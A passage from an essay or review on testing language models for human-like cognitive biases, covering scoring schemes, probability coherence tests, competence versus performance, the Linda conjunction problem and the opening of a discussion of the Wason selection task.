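GPT-4 is rated the most human-like of the seven models, at 73.3 per cent. Almost all of this is correct answers reached by sound reasoning, and only 4.2 per cent is human bias. A model that solved every puzzle perfectly would be rated 100 per cent human-like, although people mostly get these puzzles wrong. The label means that a person could have given the answer, which is how Binz and Schulz first explained it.

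The scheme also seems too narrow about which mistakes count as human-like. In the hospital problem, the studied bias is to think that hospital size makes no difference. A scorer who applied the definition strictly would count "the larger hospital" as an error that isn't human-like, yet 12 of the 50 students gave that answer. Some of the 299 answers in the "other error" column may therefore be mistakes that people make too. Comparing how often models and people give each possible answer would settle this better than sorting answers by whether they are human-like.

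### Adding scores together

Benchmarks combine many tests into one number. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathers tests from psychology, economics, game theory and other fields and converts every result to a scale from 0 to 1. It reports overall cognitive science scores of 0.58 for people, 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 0.79 for DeepSeek-V3.

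Each overall score is the plain average of 17 rows. Most rows record accuracy on problems, but four come from questionnaires on which the model describes how it thinks, such as how much it prefers analysis to intuition. Psychologists use these scales because people's answers tend to go with how well they reason. This cannot be assumed of language models, and the results for Alibaba's Qwen-32b suggest that it may not hold. The model got a perfect 1.00 for describing itself as a rational thinker, but scored 0.33 on abstract versions of Wason's card puzzle and 0.17 on problems that require withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives, where people average 0.56.

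Removing the four questionnaires would not change the overall results much. DeepSeek-V3 would score 0.82, o1 0.80 and people 0.57. GPT-4o and Qwen-32b tie at 0.68 in the published table, but GPT-4o would come out slightly ahead. Weighting every row equally has a larger effect. A deductive reasoning test with 100 questions counts as much as a test of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. The models score only 0, 0.5 or 1 on the second test, so it almost certainly has few questions. Qwen-32b scores 1 on it and o1 scores 0.

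The benchmark's economic tests also reward conflicting behaviour. One question offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, a bet worth $15 on average. A model that declines the bet appears loss-averse and scores lower. Elsewhere in the same set, a model scores higher for being less willing to take risks. Each scoring rule has some support in the literature, but no single account of rationality is consistent with the average of the two.

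### Whether varying answers are irrational

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the same model, given the same question, often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. They call this "another type of irrationality" and see it as a clear difference between models and people.

Their data cannot show such a difference, because the people in the original experiments answered only once. When 10 of 50 students chose the smaller hospital, the variation was between students. Nobody knows how many would have answered differently a month later, with no memory of the first time. When researchers did ask people the same question repeatedly, their answers varied too. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite experiments going back to 1951 in which people changed their choices between gambles, or their probability estimates, within a short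 time and without learning anything new.

It is also unclear whether the inconsistency is supposed to belong to the individual responses or to the model. No run had access to the others, so if each response is a separate subject, disagreement among ten runs is no more irrational than disagreement among ten students. If the subject is the model, its answer is arguably the whole distribution over possible replies. The model imagined earlier, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the three hospital answers, would have the same distribution in every run, and only the random draw would differ.

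One can still criticise drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities. If the percentages are reasonable degrees of confidence, which assumes that a model has any, a system that always gave its top answer would be right 60 per cent of the time, whereas one that drew in proportion would be right 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Psychologists call drawing in proportion "probability matching" when people do it, and Zhou and colleagues count it as a bias. In a language model, though, it comes from the temperature setting, which the developer or the tester chooses.

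Variation is still worth reporting. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi expect most users to keep a model's default settings. A person who asks a medical question sees one answer and cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. That is a serious fault in a product, whatever it implies about the model's reasoning.

Answers that change with the wording are better evidence of irrationality than answers that vary through random sampling. Binz and Schulz ran GPT-3 at temperature zero, so its answers involved no random sampling. When they listed the cards in Wason's puzzle as 4, 7, A and K instead of A, K, 4 and 7, GPT-3 switched from the correct pair, A and 7, to A and K. The order of the cards doesn't affect which of them could break the rule.

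### Tests that need no answer key

An experimenter who compares a model's answers with one another may not need to know the correct answers at all. A coherence norm requires only that the answers fit together. Zhu and Griffiths used a set of equations that hold for any two events. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, because adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the cases where both events happen, and subtracting P(A and B) removes the extra count. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain on some day at 60 per cent, of cold at 50, of both at 35 and of at least one at 80. The sum is −5 percentage points instead of zero, so we can tell that at least one of the four numbers is wrong without checking weather records.

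Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about weather in England on a random day in 2025. The rest were mostly about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union by then. They asked about each event and each combination separately, and told the models to reply with only a number. They ran the questions at temperature 0, and five times at temperature 1.

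No model was fully coherent, though the larger model in each family came closer. The errors also followed a pattern known from experiments on people. The equation above has two terms with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, and in people its average comes out near zero. Equations with more plus terms than minus terms come out above zero, and the bigger the surplus, the bigger the error. A lazy subject who always answers "50 per cent" shows why the balance matters. That subject satisfies the first equation exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 is zero, but fails this one by a wide margin:

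P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Here the same replies give 0.5. A test of coherence therefore needs several equations, because thoughtless answers can pass one of them.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. A person asked for a probability brings a few cases to mind, counts how many fit, and then pulls the result towards the middle, as one should when the sample is small. If the sample has *N* cases and *β* measures the strength of the pull, the average answer for an event with underlying probability *θ* is

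(*N*θ + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

If *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, each answer is 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy the second equation, but the subject reports 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, which miss it by 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training to predict the next word may lead models to do something similar, but a rival theory based on random noise fits their data equally well.

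If the conjecture is right, it also supplies a vindicatory argument, which presents an apparent bias as a reasonable response. Each estimate is sensible on its own, since someone who can recall only three days, all of them rainy, should not conclude that it always rains. The estimates break the rules of probability only when taken together. This defence has a limit, because Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proved in 2010 that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. But coherent probabilities can still be wrong, as when a model gives a fair coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 40 per cent chance of tails.

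A coherence test still depends on how the subject reads the question. In everyday English, "rainy or cold" can mean one or the other but not both. If a model read it this way and reasoned correctly, its answers would violate the first equation by exactly P(A and B), and the experimenter would record the model as incoherent.

Across the five repetitions, estimates near 50 per cent varied more than estimates near 0 or 100, which is a second resemblance to people. Some of this is unavoidable on a scale with fixed ends, because answers can average close to zero only if nearly all of them are close to zero. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the pattern in the equations.

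*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of test to recent models. It uses the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities when some condition holds and when it fails, weighted by how likely each case is. The study puts the same question in several wordings to separate the part of a model's error that varies with the wording from the part that persists, so that a merely unstable model is not mistaken for an incoherent one. Of seven frontier models, two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent incoherence that differed from item to item. Within every model, large violations were associated with inaccurate answers, so the test can help find errors when there is no answer key. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent.

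Coherence tests can also show where models and people differ. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models a set of causal puzzles that 48 New York undergraduates had already answered. In each puzzle, two independent causes could produce one effect. The text gave no probabilities, so no particular number was correct, but the answers still had to be consistent with each other. For example, if a lawn is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation. People lowered their estimates by only about 10 points in such cases, which was too little, and most models lowered theirs much more. People also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other, although the text said the causes were independent, and most models did not.

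The models did better than the students by these norms. Dettki and colleagues also found that the students allowed more for causes the text had not mentioned, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The puzzles left open whether other causes existed, so neither assumption is a mistake, though the students' would often be safer outside a laboratory.

### Competence and performance in machines

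A score measures performance rather than competence. Cohen used the idea of competence to defend people against psychologists' conclusions, but researchers who study machines have mostly used it as a reason to check test conditions.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) bases its approach on the study of infants and animals. Babies who drop their toys may have poor control of their hands rather than no knowledge of gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that floated without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they had expected the floating objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable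 to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone proposed making comparisons between humans and machines fair by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. He was writing mainly about image recognition, but tests of bias raise the same problem. Zhu and Griffiths let their models answer only with a number, and one of the Llama models in the 2023 study received an instruction that the other two did not. Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in research on grammar. An earlier study had reported that people handle deeply nested sentences better than language models do, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

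Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a normative standard under ideal conditions. The definition doesn't mention knowledge, which a sceptic might say no machine has. Because it takes a standard as given, better test conditions can show whether a model is able to follow a rule, but not whether it should.

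They describe several obstacles that can hide a competence, one of which is an extra demand in the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to check which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results because it did not also require the model to judge grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a base model could not answer a question about a character's false belief in the required format but still gave the right continuation a higher probability.

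Another obstacle is too little computation, as when a model must answer at once without writing out its steps. One mechanism inside a model can also interfere with another. In small networks trained on a form of arithmetic, researchers found that a general method was already in place while memorised answers were still interfering with the output. Something like this might explain GPT-3's reply to the nonsensical question about the bat, but Binz and Schulz could not check because they had no access to the model's internal workings.

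This way of thinking risks making competence impossible to disprove, which was Kahneman's complaint about Cohen, because a defender of the model can always suggest another obstacle. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reasonably require the obstacle to explain the failure at least as well as a missing capacity would. For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as tokens, not letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about their ability to count. Grzankowski and colleagues add that psychologists do not take the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, as proof that people cannot reason about such probabilities. People use a different heuristic in some settings, and a model's biases may also be limited to certain settings.

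Researchers can then test the explanation by removing the obstacle, but the result may still be open to dispute. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched people at completing patterns of letters, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models got worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version required counting, which models did badly without tools. Counting was an outside obstacle only if keeping track of positions is not part of reasoning by analogy, and a further experiment alone cannot decide that.

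Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the habit of treating any method that differs from the human one as a sign that the machine lacks real competence. A model that learned a general way of adding numbers would be competent at addition even if no person added like that, while one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not. Human thinking is arguably the only clear example we have, and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every reasoner must meet. In tests of bias, then, a correct answer should not lose marks for unfamiliar reasoning if that reasoning is valid and works on new cases. The scheme in the 2023 study allows for this in principle, although it would label such an answer "human-like".

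Human performance needs to be assessed with the same care. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this can happen in tests of grammar, when researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but overlook people's slips. On the abstract card puzzles in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o does badly by the standard of logic, scoring 0.33, but it does better than people, who average 0.19.

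## The conjunction rule as the standard: the Linda problem

The Linda problem tests the conjunction rule, one of the simplest rules of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as a single woman of 31, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85 per cent) chose the second answer, which is scored as wrong.

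The norm behind the key is the conjunction rule: two things together are never more probable than either of them alone. Bank tellers are either active feminists or not, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B. If 3 in every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 2 of those 3 are active feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 3 per cent and the probability that she is both is 2 per cent. This is a coherence norm, so applying it doesn't require knowing Linda's actual job.

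The conjunction rule also holds in several rivals to standard probability theory. Tversky and Kahneman listed some of them, including Cohen's own "Baconian" theory, so his defence that subjects may be using a different theory does not justify their answers here. Most critics have argued instead that the students were answering a different question.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction error to the representativeness heuristic. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and when students ranked eight statements about her, the rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. Even among doctoral students in decision science, 85 per cent ranked the conjunction as more probable than "bank teller". In another group, 65 per cent found an argument from resemblance more convincing than the argument that every feminist bank teller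 is a bank teller. Yet in interviews most untrained subjects accepted the rule in the abstract, and few defended their answers, with one saying, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

### "Bank teller" heard as "bank teller and not a feminist"

When a host offers "tea, or tea with milk", the first option means tea without milk. A student who reads Linda's options the same way compares feminist bank tellers with bank tellers who are not feminists. The example above has two feminist bank tellers and one who is not a feminist, so the popular answer would be correct on this reading.

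Tversky and Kahneman thought of this objection and tried several versions of the problem to meet it.

| Version of the Linda problem | People | Favoured the conjunction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85 |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82 |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57 |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56 |
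| Rate each (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 64 | 36 |

They argued that people who rate each statement separately have no reason to read a contrast into them. This is only partly convincing, since these people could still see both statements. The "whether or not" version spells out the intended meaning. With that wording, the share of students who broke the rule fell from 82 to 57 per cent on the same scale, which is still a majority. Some students may have been reading a contrast into the original wording, or the new wording may have made it easier to see that one group contains the other.

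People cannot contrast the two statements if each person sees only one. When separate groups ranked them among the same five others, the conjunction was still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for "bank teller" among students without statistical training. No individual broke the rule, but the two groups' judgements are inconsistent with each other.

The clearest evidence comes from a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked internists to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. The options included partial paralysis, which is unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms. Of the 62 doctors asked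 how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they had assumed that the patient might have others too.

In 2004, Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson asked people which description of a randomly chosen Scandinavian was most probable: blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. Because the third option was listed separately, people were unlikely to read "blond hair" as "blond hair without blue eyes". Many still chose the conjunction "blond hair and blue eyes".

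The word "and" can also mislead because it has several meanings, as Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) stress in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. Tversky and Kahneman had tested for such misreadings with a question about the tennis player Björn Borg. Most people ranked "lose the first set but win the match" above "lose the first set". Another group marked which results fitted each description, and almost everyone in it read the descriptions in the standard way. But those descriptions used "but", which is harder to misread than "and", so the check doesn't rule out misreadings in every puzzle.

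### "Probable" heard as "plausible"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed to a different word, "probable". Dictionaries define it partly as plausible or credible, and a story can become more credible as it gains detail. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners assume what a speaker tells them is relevant. The description of Linda is irrelevant under the conjunction rule, since the answer would be the same without it. Students who assume the experimenter described her for a reason will therefore look for a sense of "probable" that makes the description matter.

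They asked 18 students in Munich to do the problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who knew little German. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase. This supports the objection, though people who explain a word after answering may be describing the answer they gave. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", but that reading does little to justify the error, because if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is at least as possible that she is a bank teller. "Plausibility" is a better justification, because a story can be plausible without being likely.

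In a second experiment, 90 students in Salzburg answered the Linda problem, and about half of them first rated how typical Linda was of each group. Hertwig and Gigerenzer expected this rating to lead more students to understand "probable" mathematically, because it gave the description a use and made a second question about typicality seem pointless. With the rating, violations of the conjunction rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the effect so much larger.

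Some students gave the right answer for a bad reason. In the group that rated typicality and thought aloud, 16 students ranked the conjunction last. Five mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but seven wrongly thought that nobody could be both.

A bet avoids the word "probable" altogether. In the betting version in the table, 56 per cent still chose the conjunction, although a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet wins and sometimes when it loses. Tversky and Kahneman also set a problem that has no person or story in it. Someone rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and the player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up. Two of the sequences on offer were

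- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red.

The second sequence contains the first, so the second can never appear without the first. But the second has a larger share of green, which makes it look more like the die, and 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose it. An ambiguous word cannot explain their choice. They probably missed that one sequence contained the other, which is the relation the conjunction rule describes.

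### Whether one woman can have a probability

A more radical objection is that the conjunction rule does not apply to the Linda problem at all. Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory, and that researchers had ignored basic distinctions such as that between a single case and a relative frequency. Some statisticians hold that a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. On this view, it makes sense to give the probability that a tossed coin lands heads, but not the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. Probability theory would then not cover statements about Linda, so no ranking of them could break its rules.

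Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996. They argued that a patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if we cannot give a number for that patient's chance of survival, and that most people would think it a mistake to deny this. Their reply is good because the conjunction rule only requires ranking the probabilities. A strict frequentist who refuses to assign a probability to a statement about Linda can still see which of the two bets is better. The objection also doesn't apply to the die problem, since anyone can roll a die repeatedly.

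The objection did draw attention to a large effect of wording. When researchers ask how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, most people follow the rule, and none of the 20 students in one of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's studies broke it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that thinking about a group of people makes it easier to see that one set contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable". Hertwig and Kahneman later ran joint experiments on the dispute, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), and still disagreed about what the results meant. On either explanation, people who answer the frequency question correctly must have some grasp of the rule, so their errors on the original problem are better evidence about performance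 than about competence.

### More support but less probability

Another account holds that people judge how strongly the description supports each statement. Philosophers of science call this confirmation. Evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if it raises its probability, and one simple measure of support is the size of the increase:

support = P(*H* given *E*) − P(*H*).

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 women are bank tellers, and 100 of those tellers are active feminists. Linda's description fits 1,000 of the women, including 10 of the feminist tellers and 5 of the other tellers.

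| Statement | Before the description | After the description | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 2,000 in 100,000 (2.0%) | 15 in 1,000 (1.5%) | −0.5 points |
| Feminist bank teller | 100 in 100,000 (0.1%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) | +0.9 points |

The description makes "bank teller" less probable than before and "feminist bank teller" ten times as probable, but "bank teller" is still the more probable of the two. Someone who chose the conjunction would have correctly identified which statement the description supports more, but the answer would be wrong because the question asks which statement is more probable.

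People often want to know how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a detective asks which suspicion a clue strengthens. But a person who has to act on the answer needs the probability. Of the 1,000 women who fit the description, 15 are bank tellers and 10 of those are feminists, so a bet on "bank teller" would win more often than a bet on "feminist bank teller".

Tversky and Kahneman had considered a related idea, that people judge how probable the description would be if the statement were true. They objected that this made no sense in the Borg example, since nobody would ask how likely he was to reach the final given how the final went. That objection need not rule out the support account, because what people knew about Borg supported the claim that he would win without their having to reason backwards from the result.

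Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo tested the support account directly in 2013. They described someone with a degree in violin performance and asked how likely it was that this person was an expert mountaineer, either alone or with a further detail. In one version the detail was giving music lessons, which the degree supports. In another it was owning an umbrella, which is very common but unrelated to violins. People made the error more often with the music lessons, so it depended on how well the degree supported the detail rather than on how probable the detail was. This is good evidence about what people do, but the error is excusable only if they had reason to think that the question was about support.

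### Language models and the name Linda

A language model learns from ordinary English, in which "probable" can mean "plausible" and "tea" can mean "tea without milk". One wrong answer to a Linda problem is therefore consistent with every reading above. Comparing answers to two versions of a problem is more useful, if each reading predicts the same answer to both.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, made such comparisons with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They used GPT-4 to help write new conjunction problems from lists of occupations, short stories, diseases and famous names, so that the models could not have seen them. They then changed details that do not matter to the rule and counted the problems that each model solved in only one of the two versions. A model that applied the rule should solve only the original version about as often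 as it solves only the changed one. The researchers call a predictable shift in one direction "token bias".

One experiment replaced a fitting detail with an irrelevant one. For example, the detail added to a description of a law enforcement worker who cares about his cultural heritage was either that he joins cultural preservation organisations or that he learns the ukulele. Across 400 problems, GPT-4o, answering directly, solved 360 only when the added detail was irrelevant and 5 only when it was fitting. Of 54 combinations of model and prompt, 51 showed a statistically significant shift in this direction. Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts this result, but so do the rival readings, because an irrelevant hobby neither improves the story nor gains support from it. The experiment therefore shows that the models did not apply the conjunction rule consistently, but not whether they had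 misunderstood the question.

The best-known experiment replaced "Linda" with "Bob" in a worked example that came before the test question. With Bob in the example, accuracy fell significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. Of 500 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. The figures for Mistral Large were 286 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly (14 and 18), but did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

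Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name, but the Bob and Linda examples also differ in other ways. Bob is a keen environmentalist, and his options are working for a renewable energy company, or doing that and belonging to an environmental group. His job fits his description, unlike Linda's. In the printed version, the correct option comes second for Bob but first for Linda, and it also comes first in most of the templates for the test questions. If the experiment kept that order, a model that merely copied the position of the right answer would have done well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example.

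The result still reflects badly on the models. The test question was the same word for word, and both examples illustrated the same rule. The famous Linda puzzle may signal an exercise in probability, as the typicality question seems to have done for the students in Salzburg, but a solved example about Bob ought to send the same signal. Whether the models recognised a familiar name or copied a position, they had not learned the general rule from the example.

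Jiang and colleagues also replaced celebrities' names with unknown ones in the test questions themselves. In one problem, the choice is between Taylor Swift's next tour opening with a flop and its opening with a flop but going on to sell more than a million tickets. The other version is about someone called Lauren. GPT-4 Turbo solved 21 of 100 problems only with the unknown name and 5 only with the celebrity. Jiang and colleagues report that celebrity names misled every model under every prompt, but only 19 of their 54 comparisons were significant. A celebrity's name also carries information. Taylor Swift is much likelier than an unknown Lauren to recover from a flop, so the longer story is more plausible about her, and a model that took "likely" to mean "plausible" would shift its answers in this way.

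A cleaner test would replace one unknown name with another that implies nothing different about the person, and change nothing else. The swap cannot affect what "probable", "and" or "bank teller" means, or how strongly the description supports either statement. If a model failed only after the swap, none of the alternative readings could justify the failure.

### Replacing the suggestive words

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, removed the story instead. Their puzzle, from earlier work by Gaurav Suri and colleagues, describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. The models had to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose the second answer in all 20 of their runs. Google's Gemini declined to choose 19 times and chose the second answer once.

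The answer key is correct, but the error is smaller than in the Linda problem. The woman is already reading, so she very probably likes to read, which is roughly the reason GPT-4 gave for choosing the conjunction. If 98 per cent of artists who read in cafés like reading, the conjunction is only slightly less probable than "artist" alone. GPT-4 was right that the second detail was nearly certain, but that can only bring the two probabilities close together, not make the conjunction more probable.

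Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless strings, a method they call hashing. The question became whether X is "b321" or "b321 who 4l5i". They tried one version with neutral descriptions of the hidden words, such as "a property describing their hair", and one without. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | Original wording (of 20) | Strings with descriptions (of 10) | Strings without descriptions (of 10) |
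|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for individual models do not show the steady improvement that the totals suggest (0 of 80 against 13 and 14 of 40). GPT-4 did perfectly with the descriptions and almost always failed without them, while Gemini did the reverse. Counting Gemini's 19 refusals as errors also exaggerates the gain, since adding the descriptions took it from mostly declining to answer to choosing the conjunction every time.

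The remaining errors are more informative than the improvement. A string such as "4l5i" evokes no stereotype and adds little to any story, although both versions included a note that it might be linked to what X was doing. The models still chose the longer option in about two-thirds of the runs, and some explained that it was more specific or had more content. Resemblance to a stereotype can't explain this choice, and plausibility is a weak excuse for it when the detail has no meaning. The models seem to have favored extra detail for its own sake, which is nearly the opposite of what the conjunction rule implies.

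Two models that reason before answering did better on the original café puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 6 of 10 runs and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking in all 10.

### Models of 2026

By 2026 the best general models had largely stopped making the classic errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found that models such as ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 solved most famous probability puzzles almost perfectly, but that average performance fell by more than 20 per cent when the same puzzles were disguised. That study covered probability puzzles in general. A more direct test of the conjunction rule used Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on its answers.

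Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev the original problem and an adaptation of the same form, in which the options are that a person has a certain job, or has that job and belongs to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of the adaptation, where its average confidence was about 95 per cent. Jev should have failed both problems if it took "probable" to mean "plausible", and passed both if it was applying the conjunction rule.

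Running one question 500 times tests only that question, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more. Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of 15,000 responses. It got 11 of the questions right every time and 9 wrong every time. The questions differed in how plausible the added detail was, as well as in subject, wording and language, so a plausibility reading might explain some of this variation.

The order of the options also mattered. Jev was right 40 per cent of the time when the conjunction came first and 52 per cent when it came second. A reader who has just seen "a bank teller and an activist" may be more likely to read "a bank teller" as "only a bank teller", so the first objection to the answer key could explain part of the gap. But Tversky and Kahneman reversed the options for half of their 142 students and found no effect. In two of Jev's scenarios, reversing the options changed its accuracy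 from 0 to 100 per cent.

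## Logic or information gain as the standard: the Wason selection task

Most critics of the Linda problem accept the conjunction rule and argue about how the students understood the question. Critics of the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, also argue about which normative standard applies.

The experimenter lays out four cards and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces show A, K, 2 and 7. Subjects must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

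The rule has the form "if *p*, then *q*", where *p* is having a vowel and *q* is having an even number. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would make it false. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so both need turning. The K can't break the rule because it has no vowel. The 2 can't break it either, though it is a tempting choice. A vowel on its back would fit the rule, and a consonant would be irrelevant. The answer key is therefore A and 7, or *p* and not-*q*.

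Very few people choose these cards. Stich reports that only 5 of 128 university students in one group solved an abstract version. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) report the usual mistakes that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird found: 46 per cent of subjects chose *p* and *q*, and 33 per cent chose *p* alone.

Some of these people may have taken "if" to mean "if and only if", as a child does when told "if you tidy your room, you can have an ice cream". An even number with a consonant would then break the rule too, and the right answer would be all four cards. But at most a tenth of the subjects chose all four, so this reading doesn't justify the common answers.

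People do much better with a version about envelopes. The rule is "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (five old pence), and 22 of 24 subjects correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one without a 5d stamp. This version has the same logical form as the card version, but it may be a different task, because a postal rule remains in force when someone breaks it. A sensible person will therefore look for letters that break the rule, and only those two envelopes could. The result shows that people can find a counterexample when they have a reason to look for one, but it doesn't settle whether looking for counterexamples is the best way to test a claim about cards.

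### Choosing the most informative cards

Logic determines which cards could make the rule false. The answer key also depends on the assumption that a person testing a rule should try to falsify it. Oaksford and Chater trace this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper and think philosophers of science were right to abandon it. Under their rival norm, a person should choose the evidence expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

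Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking tripe eaters how they feel is useful, and asking sick people what they ate is often useful too. Asking healthy people whether they have eaten tripe could refute the hypothesis, but most of them won't have eaten it, whether or not it is harmful. Asking people who don't eat tripe how they feel is no help in testing the hypothesis.

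To make this precise, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. Under dependence, every card with *p* also has *q*. Under independence, *q* is just as common with *p* as without it. They measure a person's uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(*H*) log₂ P(*H*),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives 0. The expected gain from a card is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after turning it.

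Suppose that *p* and *q* are both rare, with P(*p*) = 0.1 and P(*q* given not-*p*) = 0.1, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

- **The *p* card.** Its back shows *q* for certain under dependence and 10 per cent of the time under independence, so the overall chance is 55 per cent. Seeing *q* raises confidence in dependence to 91 per cent, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Seeing not-*q* refutes dependence and leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so the expected gain is 0.76.
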